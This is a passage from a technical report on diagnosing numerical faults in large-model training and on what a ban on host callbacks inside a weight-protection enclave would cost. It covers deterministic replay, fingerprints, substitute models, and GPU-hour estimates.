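Suppose the two values are −2.34375 and −2.359375. Their sum is −4.703125, exactly halfway between two neighboring bf16 numbers, −4.6875 and −4.71875. Small negative contributions from other tokens push the sum just past the halfway point, so it rounds to the more negative number. In one sum that Qiu and Yao examined, −4.70399 became −4.71875. A weight below 1 usually gives the product extra digits, so the sums don't consistently fall at a halfway point and the rounding isn't consistently pushed in one direction. The incoming gradient was also negative in these features,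 and multiplying it by the negative error in the output made $\varepsilon_T$ positive.

The fix changes the number that softmax subtracts when two or more scores tie for the maximum. For scores of 12, 12 and 10, it might now subtract 24 instead of 12. The probabilities are the same in exact arithmetic, but none of the exponentials is exactly 1 any more. With this change, the model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion.

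Singular values from checkpoints could have identified the layer and the heads, but the rest of the diagnosis required new runs and individual values from inside attention. The number of tied maxima started rising before the loss exploded, so computing it in-graph would have been useful, but engineers had no particular reason to do that until they understood the fault. The experiments didn't need bitwise replay, because the failure recurred reliably enough without it and each change to the program altered the bits anyway. Qiu and Yao studied one kind of failure in GPT-2. They found similar ties and patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, but that doesn't mean Llama would fail too.

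Donaghy and colleagues diagnosed another fault by substitution. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient norm in the first part of their model rose above 1,000. They ruled out the attention kernel, the order of additions, the data order and the learning rate, then found that replacing the 8-bit linear layers with bf16 ones solved the problem.

The cause was the step size used to convert weights to 8-bit integers. The optimizer was adjusting this step size during training, and if it grows to 0.1 while the weights lie between −0.04 and 0.04, every weight rounds to zero. The team now recomputes the step size from the weights at every training step, which takes about 2% of the step's time, compared with about 70% for giving up 8-bit arithmetic.

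### How much does determinism cost?

Xia and colleagues measured how much deterministic kernels added to the time of a fine-tuning step:

| Length of text, in tokens | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 25.3% |
| 2,048 | 77.4% | 49.5% |

Computing a digest (a hash of the training state) at every step added at most another 0.74% overhead. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched.

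The digest figure doesn't apply to pretraining. These tests used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so the digest covered only those matrices and their optimizer state. In pretraining, the state includes every weight. For Gensyn's model, that state is about 16 GB, and hashing it on the hosts added six seconds to each step, or about 28%. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this extra time by hashing on the GPUs.

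The kernel figures are a poor guide to pretraining too, because the slowdown depends heavily on the software. The effect on step time at ByteDance was below 0.01%, as mentioned earlier. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports minimal overhead, but DeepSeek wrote many of its own kernels. In attention, for example, each processor adds up its part of the gradient in a separate buffer, and the GPU combines the buffers in a fixed order.

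Gensyn's training program was about five times slower than an optimized PyTorch version, even without hashing, but it was designed to give identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary CPUs, which is much harder than repeating a run on the same type of chip. Reproducing a pretraining run exactly also requires a fixed order of additions between machines. Gensyn's fixed-order AllReduce took 1.6 times as long as NVIDIA's standard version on four machines and 3.5 times as long on six.

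A developer with skilled kernel engineers could probably get well below the percentages in the table, while one who just switches on deterministic settings might not.

### When a replay is too clean or too slow

If a cosmic ray flipped a bit during the original run, an exact replay will compute the right answer and won't reproduce the error. Engineers can still locate the error by comparing fingerprints from the two runs, as in Google's method and OpGuard, if the original run saved them. Without fingerprints, a clean replay mainly suggests that the text and the saved state weren't enough to cause the fault. A timing race may also not recur, and making the processors take turns during replay could remove the overlap that caused it.

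The interval between checkpoints determines how many steps engineers have to replay. K2-Horizon's checkpoints were at most 250 steps apart. If a step takes 20 seconds, replaying 250 steps takes the cluster 83 minutes. Saving after every step, as ByteRobust does, cuts the replay to one step, provided the developer keeps the checkpoints. At 10 bytes per weight for the weights and optimizer averages, a checkpoint of a 375-billion-parameter model takes up 3.75 TB, so keeping the last 250 would take nearly a petabyte.

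Engineers can also replay a step on fewer accelerators. Gensyn's replay program runs on one device, which does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds their gradients in the original order. Judging by the speed of a single machine, one of the original GPUs would need about 15 minutes to replay a step that took the cluster 28 seconds. Similarly, 128 accelerators would need about 43 minutes to repeat a 20-second step from a run on 16,384, if the model fits on them and communication takes no extra time. This is practical for one suspicious step, but replaying 250 would take more than a week.

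A single document may be enough to investigate the forward pass. DeepSeek's kernels are batch-invariant, so a token's output doesn't depend on its position in the batch. With such kernels, engineers could probably recover a suspicious document's original activations by running it alone.

### Working inside the enclave or on a substitute

A checkpoint contains all the weights, so copying one out of the enclave for analysis would defeat the purpose of banning callbacks. The analysis has to run inside the enclave, using signed programs. Every checkpoint of a run has the same layout, so engineers could get approval for a program that computes singular values long before a failure. A replay that returns a new tensor or statistic would need a new review, but the main run could continue in the meantime if a rollback had got it past the fault.

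Exact replay also helps with faults that disappear when engineers add a measurement. The engineers can compare the fingerprints of the modified program with those of the original. If the fingerprints match at every point up to the fault, the measurement hasn't changed the calculation at those points.

Engineers can instead investigate a substitute outside the enclave, where callbacks and interactive tools are allowed. The substitute could be a smaller model or one of the same design with random weights. Based on the cases described so far, the table shows which faults would probably also occur in the substitute.

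| Fault | Smaller model, trained outside | Full-size model with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Code that looks up the wrong embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Biased rounding in FlashAttention | Yes, after thousands of steps | Unlikely without training |
| MIST's loss spikes | Only if the model is deep enough | Unlikely without training |
| Drifting 8-bit step size | Probably, after about 2,000 steps | Unlikely without training |
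| Timing race | Only if tensor shapes, token patterns and timing are similar enough | More likely, if the hardware and workload match |
| Hardware fault triggered by particular values | Often not | Often not, even on the faulty chip |
| Spike that returns from one checkpoint | No | No |

Random weights are good for finding code that is wrong for almost any input, but much less useful for finding faults that depend on what the model has learned, such as the repeated patterns that let rounding errors build up in GPT-2.

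A small trained model can reproduce some of those faults, but only if it keeps the feature that causes them. Wadell and colleagues saw no spikes in models with fewer than 10 layers, so a substitute made that shallow to save time would not have reproduced them. A narrower model with the original number of layers would have been a better choice. A substitute closer to the real model in size and training can reproduce more faults, but its weights also become worth stealing.

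## What would a ban on callbacks cost?

No published study appears to compare debugging with and without callbacks, so an estimate has to rely on individual failures and on platforms that don't support callbacks. The estimate also depends on how widely the ban applies and what exceptions it allows.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | What engineers lose | What the developer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
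| No callbacks anywhere | Callbacks in every run, even on small test models | Accelerator firmware, signed programs and the check that rejects callbacks |
| No callbacks in runs that touch protected weights | Live access to tensors in the real model | The same |
| A short allowlist of reviewed callbacks | Callbacks written after a failure starts | Also the callback functions, the host's operating system and drivers, and any Python they use |
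| An emergency exception inside a sealed replay machine | Live access, and any fault that doesn't recur in a replay | For the main run, the same as under a full ban; for the replay, the machine's isolation and the people who approve its use |

Banning callbacks everywhere would protect the weights little better than banning them only inside the enclave, because the small test models outside it are rarely worth stealing. But engineers would lose callbacks outside the enclave, where they debug new architectures. A full ban would also rule out some uses unrelated to debugging. For example, JAX can use a callback to compute a Bessel function with SciPy, a scientific library that runs on CPUs.

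The main benefit of a universal ban is that code written outside the enclave could move into it unchanged. A developer could get most of this benefit without the ban by compiling each program before it goes in and rejecting any graph that contains a callback. Engineers should then test the final version without callbacks, because removing one can change how the compiler fuses the operations around it.

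**A ban limited to protected weights** still lets engineers use any tool on small models or on full-size models with random weights. They can't use callbacks to debug faults that depend on what the real model has learned.

**An allowlist** might permit one function that prints a number and another that writes part of a tensor to encrypted storage. CUDA Graphs are a partial precedent. During replay, a host function runs only if the program explicitly added it to the graph, so a reviewer could list these functions. But NVIDIA also lets programs change some parts of a graph after capture, so the developer would have to control those changes too.

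An allowlisted callback that receives whole tensors breaks the SL5 rule against unencrypted data on the host. One that receives only a norm or a maximum offers little more than an ordinary output, except that it can report a value from a step that later hangs or crashes. Ordinary outputs arrive only when the step finishes.

An emergency exception would let engineers use any callback or debugger on a group of accelerators and hosts with no network connection. Two people would have to approve each session. The engineers would load a checkpoint, the relevant batches and the training program, and take out only a short report that both approvers had read. Afterwards, they would erase the machines.

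Malicious code on the sealed machine could read all the weights, so their security depends on the machine's isolation. The code couldn't sabotage the main run directly, because nothing computed on the machine goes back into training. The machine would have to be a small cluster, since a checkpoint of a 375-billion-parameter model is several terabytes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

A ban would do little harm to routine monitoring. Engineers know in advance that they want the loss, gradient norms, the largest attention logits and a few statistics per expert, so the compiled program can return these without a callback.

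The next table makes this comparison for the faults described so far. The delays are estimates of the extra time compared with unrestricted callbacks. They assume that the developer approved programs for summaries, fingerprints and replay before the run, and that each new program takes at least a day to approve.

| Fault | Best substitute | Likely extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NaN or overflow | Summary, such as a non-finite count for each layer | Little or none |
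| Growing attention logits or experts | Summary | None if the program already records it; otherwise at least a day per new statistic |
| Spike set off by particular text | Replay that returns the loss for each token | Hours |
| Timing race or faulty kernel | Fingerprints from two runs | Little, and possibly less time than with callbacks |
| Accelerator that computes wrongly | Fingerprints, with a replay | Little or none |
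| Mistake in splitting the model across accelerators | Replay of one step outside the enclave, with random weights | None |
| Overwritten memory | Replay in which someone reads part of the tensor | A day or more |
| Biased rounding in a new kernel | Replay, plus experiments on a small model | Days, or longer if the small model stays stable |
| One-time fault with no saved fingerprints | None | Engineers may never find it |

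The last row is only partly an effect of the ban. Even without a ban, engineers usually add a callback after something goes wrong, which is too late for a fault that never happens again.

New architectures and kernels are harder because engineers don't know in advance what to measure and have to choose each measurement based on the last. Qiu and Yao traced their loss explosion first to a layer, then to certain heads, then to one matrix product, and finally to tied attention scores. If each of these four stages had required a new program inside an enclave, a 24-hour approval period would have added four days. Their model was small enough to study outside, but that may not be possible for a fault that appears only in the largest model.

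Much of this delay would come from the requirement to sign programs, which would apply to a new callback too. The ban itself would stop engineers from compiling a callback into the program before the run and having it call a Python function that they can rewrite later. Such a callback would let them investigate a new suspicion without recompiling, which makes the fault less likely to disappear. But it is also the most dangerous kind of callback, because whoever can change the function can run unreviewed code on the model's tensors.

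A developer can shorten the search by getting alternative programs approved in advance. These might include a version with attention in fp32, one with standard attention instead of FlashAttention, and one that fingerprints every operation. Zhou and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance start with simple tests, such as changing settings and switching kernels. None of these programs or tests requires a callback.

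### Platforms without callbacks

Some engineers already work without callbacks for technical reasons. AWS's *JAX NeuronX Known Issues*, updated in March 2026, says that JAX doesn't support host callbacks on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The functions in `jax.debug` and checkify that rely on callbacks therefore don't work there. Checkify can instead return an error as an ordinary value, but AWS doesn't specify whether that method works on Trainium.

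Trainium doesn't support `jax.lax.cond` either, so the earlier example that prints only large attention logits would fail for two reasons. An engineer could still return the largest logit at every step. To freeze a ring buffer after an alarm, the program would still have to compute the updated buffer, then select the old one instead.

AWS's *How to debug models in PyTorch NeuronX* describes several alternatives to callbacks in an older version of the software. This version collects operations into a graph and runs them only when the program prints a tensor or marks the end of a step. Printing in the middle of a step forces an extra compilation, while printing after the step adds almost no overhead because the values already exist. Engineers can also switch to a debugging mode that compiles and runs each operation separately.

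The guide's last resort is a snapshot, which saves a compiled graph with its inputs or outputs. One older version could take a snapshot automatically when a NaN appeared. AWS warns that these files may contain weights, optimizer state, intermediate tensors and gradients, which customers should consider before sending the files to its engineers. Such a snapshot is a greater theft risk than a callback that prints one number.

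In October 2026, AWS released a public beta that runs PyTorch directly on Trainium (AWS, 2026). It offers eager mode for research and debugging and `torch.compile` for production, so engineers can run Python between operations while they look for a fault, then compile the model when they need speed.

CUDA Graphs impose a similar division on NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's *Quick Checklist* rules out even `print(tensor)` in captured code. Hooks can also fail without warning. In an example from NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, an engineer captures a three-layer model, then attaches a hook to the model and to each layer. Only the model's own hook runs, because the replay never calls the layers' Python code.

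Engineers also have to turn off some safety checks. NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs*, a guide for one of its training libraries, requires them to disable the library's NaN checks on the loss and gradients when they capture the whole forward and backward pass. It recommends making the eager version stable first, then capturing the smallest useful part of the model and expanding from there.

If the captured version gives wrong results, NVIDIA's *Debugging Strategies* suggests saving tensors inside the graph and comparing their maximum, minimum, norm and mean with those from an eager run. Engineers can then capture less and less of the model until they find the operation responsible.

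Summaries inside a CUDA Graph have pitfalls of their own:

- **Frozen step numbers.** The graph stores ordinary Python numbers as constants. A ring buffer that uses a Python step counter would write to the same row at every step, so the counter has to be a tensor on the GPU.
- **Overwritten outputs.** Each replay puts its results in the same memory. In NVIDIA's example, three replays compute 1, 2 and 5, but a program that saves the outputs without copying them ends up with 5, 5 and 5.

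Google's Pathways system shows how a developer could keep research code away from most hosts. Ordinary JAX training on many machines runs a copy of the Python program on every accelerator host, while Pathways uses one Python program to direct all the accelerators. According to Google Cloud's *Port JAX workloads to Pathways*, engineers can still run their own Python on the accelerator hosts by starting an additional process. A developer could leave that process out, but Google Cloud strongly recommends using it to load data in large runs, so the developer would need a reviewed data loader instead. Google Cloud doesn't list callbacks as unsupported, so Pathways isn't an example of a ban.

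These platforms show that engineers can train models without callbacks in the production program. They are weaker evidence about a weight enclave, because engineers on all of them can still read tensors on the host in other ways. None of the guides reports how long debugging takes.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they tested the blocking tracer that made some bugs disappear. The tracer slowed training by a factor of 3.75, compared with 1.82 for OpGuard's most thorough mode, but it didn't use callbacks.

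### Why PyTorch teams would lose more

In a compiled JAX program, Python runs only between training steps. A ban on callbacks would remove only one kind of operation from the graph. Engineers would have to return the values they want to inspect as outputs, which is tedious but doesn't change how they train the model.

Eager PyTorch has no such boundary, so banning hooks would achieve little if an engineer could still call `print(x)`. The developer would have to require a compiled program with no graph breaks.

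That can mean rewriting much of the training code. CUDA Graphs, for instance, require fixed tensor shapes, and Python can't choose the next operation based on a value on the GPU. Capturing the whole forward and backward pass can also raise peak memory use by 50 to 100%. Graph capture doesn't always make training faster. In one of NVIDIA's tests, a partly captured model took 42.00 seconds per step, compared with 41.36 seconds in eager mode.

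The team would also have to adapt its debugging tools. TTrace and SCOUT use PyTorch hooks, and OpGuard needs a short eager run to choose its comparison points. Engineers could do some of this work outside the enclave with random weights. A team that already trains with `torch.compile` would have less to change.

Compilation alone doesn't stop the host from reading tensors. After a CUDA Graph finishes, ordinary Python on the host can copy the graph's results from GPU memory. The developer still needs hardware that blocks such access, whichever framework the team uses.

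### An estimate in GPU-hours

If a ban adds $d$ days of diagnosis and $N$ GPUs sit idle throughout, the loss in GPU-hours is

$$24 \times N \times d .$$

For 1,000 GPUs and five days, this comes to 120,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $240,000.

ByteDance's engineers spent five days searching for the embedding bug on a job of about a thousand GPUs. Nobody had banned callbacks there, so the case shows how long a difficult diagnosis can take, but not how much time a ban would add. Across the 11 failures for which Zhou and colleagues had reliable records, manual searches took a median of four days and at most 14, far longer than searches with OpGuard. A team with good fingerprints but no callbacks might therefore find such bugs sooner than a team with only callbacks.

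The loss changes a great deal with both assumptions:

| Extra diagnosis time | 64 GPUs | 1,000 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,536 | 24,000 | 393,000 |
| 5 days | 7,680 | 120,000 | 1.97 million |
| 14 days | 21,504 | 336,000 | 5.51 million |

The first column of figures is for a team that rolls back, continues the main run and sets aside 64 GPUs to investigate. The last column is for a run the size of Llama 3's that stops completely, in which case five idle days would waste $3.9 million at the same price.

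Whether the main run can continue therefore matters more than a few extra days of investigation. K2-Horizon's engineers continued their run after dozens of spikes they never explained. A team can't safely do that if it suspects a bug is still damaging the weights.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a substitute is worthwhile. Continuous fingerprinting that slows a 50-day run by 1% adds half a day, so it is worthwhile if it has at least a 10% chance of preventing a five-day stop. The number of GPUs doesn't change this threshold, because the GPU time used by the slowdown and the stop grows in the same proportion. The calculation leaves out salaries, the cost of building the tools and the value of releasing a model earlier.

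### The case for and against

A developer can replace lost GPU time but can't undo the theft of its weights. Even the $3.9 million loss is about 5% of the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost, and $240,000 is about 0.3%. A ban that prevented one theft could save more than many slow investigations would cost.

A ban might also improve debugging, because engineers who can't add callbacks after a failure have a strong reason to build summaries, fingerprints and replay before the run. In ByteDance's tests, fingerprints covering nearly every operation located bugs far more precisely than hand-placed probes did. A ban is also easy to enforce in a compiled program, because a check only has to detect whether the graph contains a callback. An allowlist requires someone to judge each function, and it would probably grow after every incident.

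The main objection is that published cases are a biased sample. Teams tend to describe the faults they solved, often in models that turned out well, so their accounts may understate how often engineers need to inspect a tensor they hadn't planned to monitor. A ban would hurt most in the first large run of a new design, when the team knows least about what to measure. If diagnosis is slower, a team might also roll back and continue training without finding the cause. Some hardware faults damage a model while barely changing its loss, so the team might then release a model damaged by a fault the team could have found.

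Engineers under pressure might also turn to something riskier than a callback, such as a full snapshot or a checkpoint copied to a less protected machine. A sealed replay machine would reduce that temptation by giving them an approved way to inspect the real model. A ban also helps less on current hardware, and if it left eager mode and ordinary tensor copies available, it would inconvenience engineers while doing little to protect the weights.
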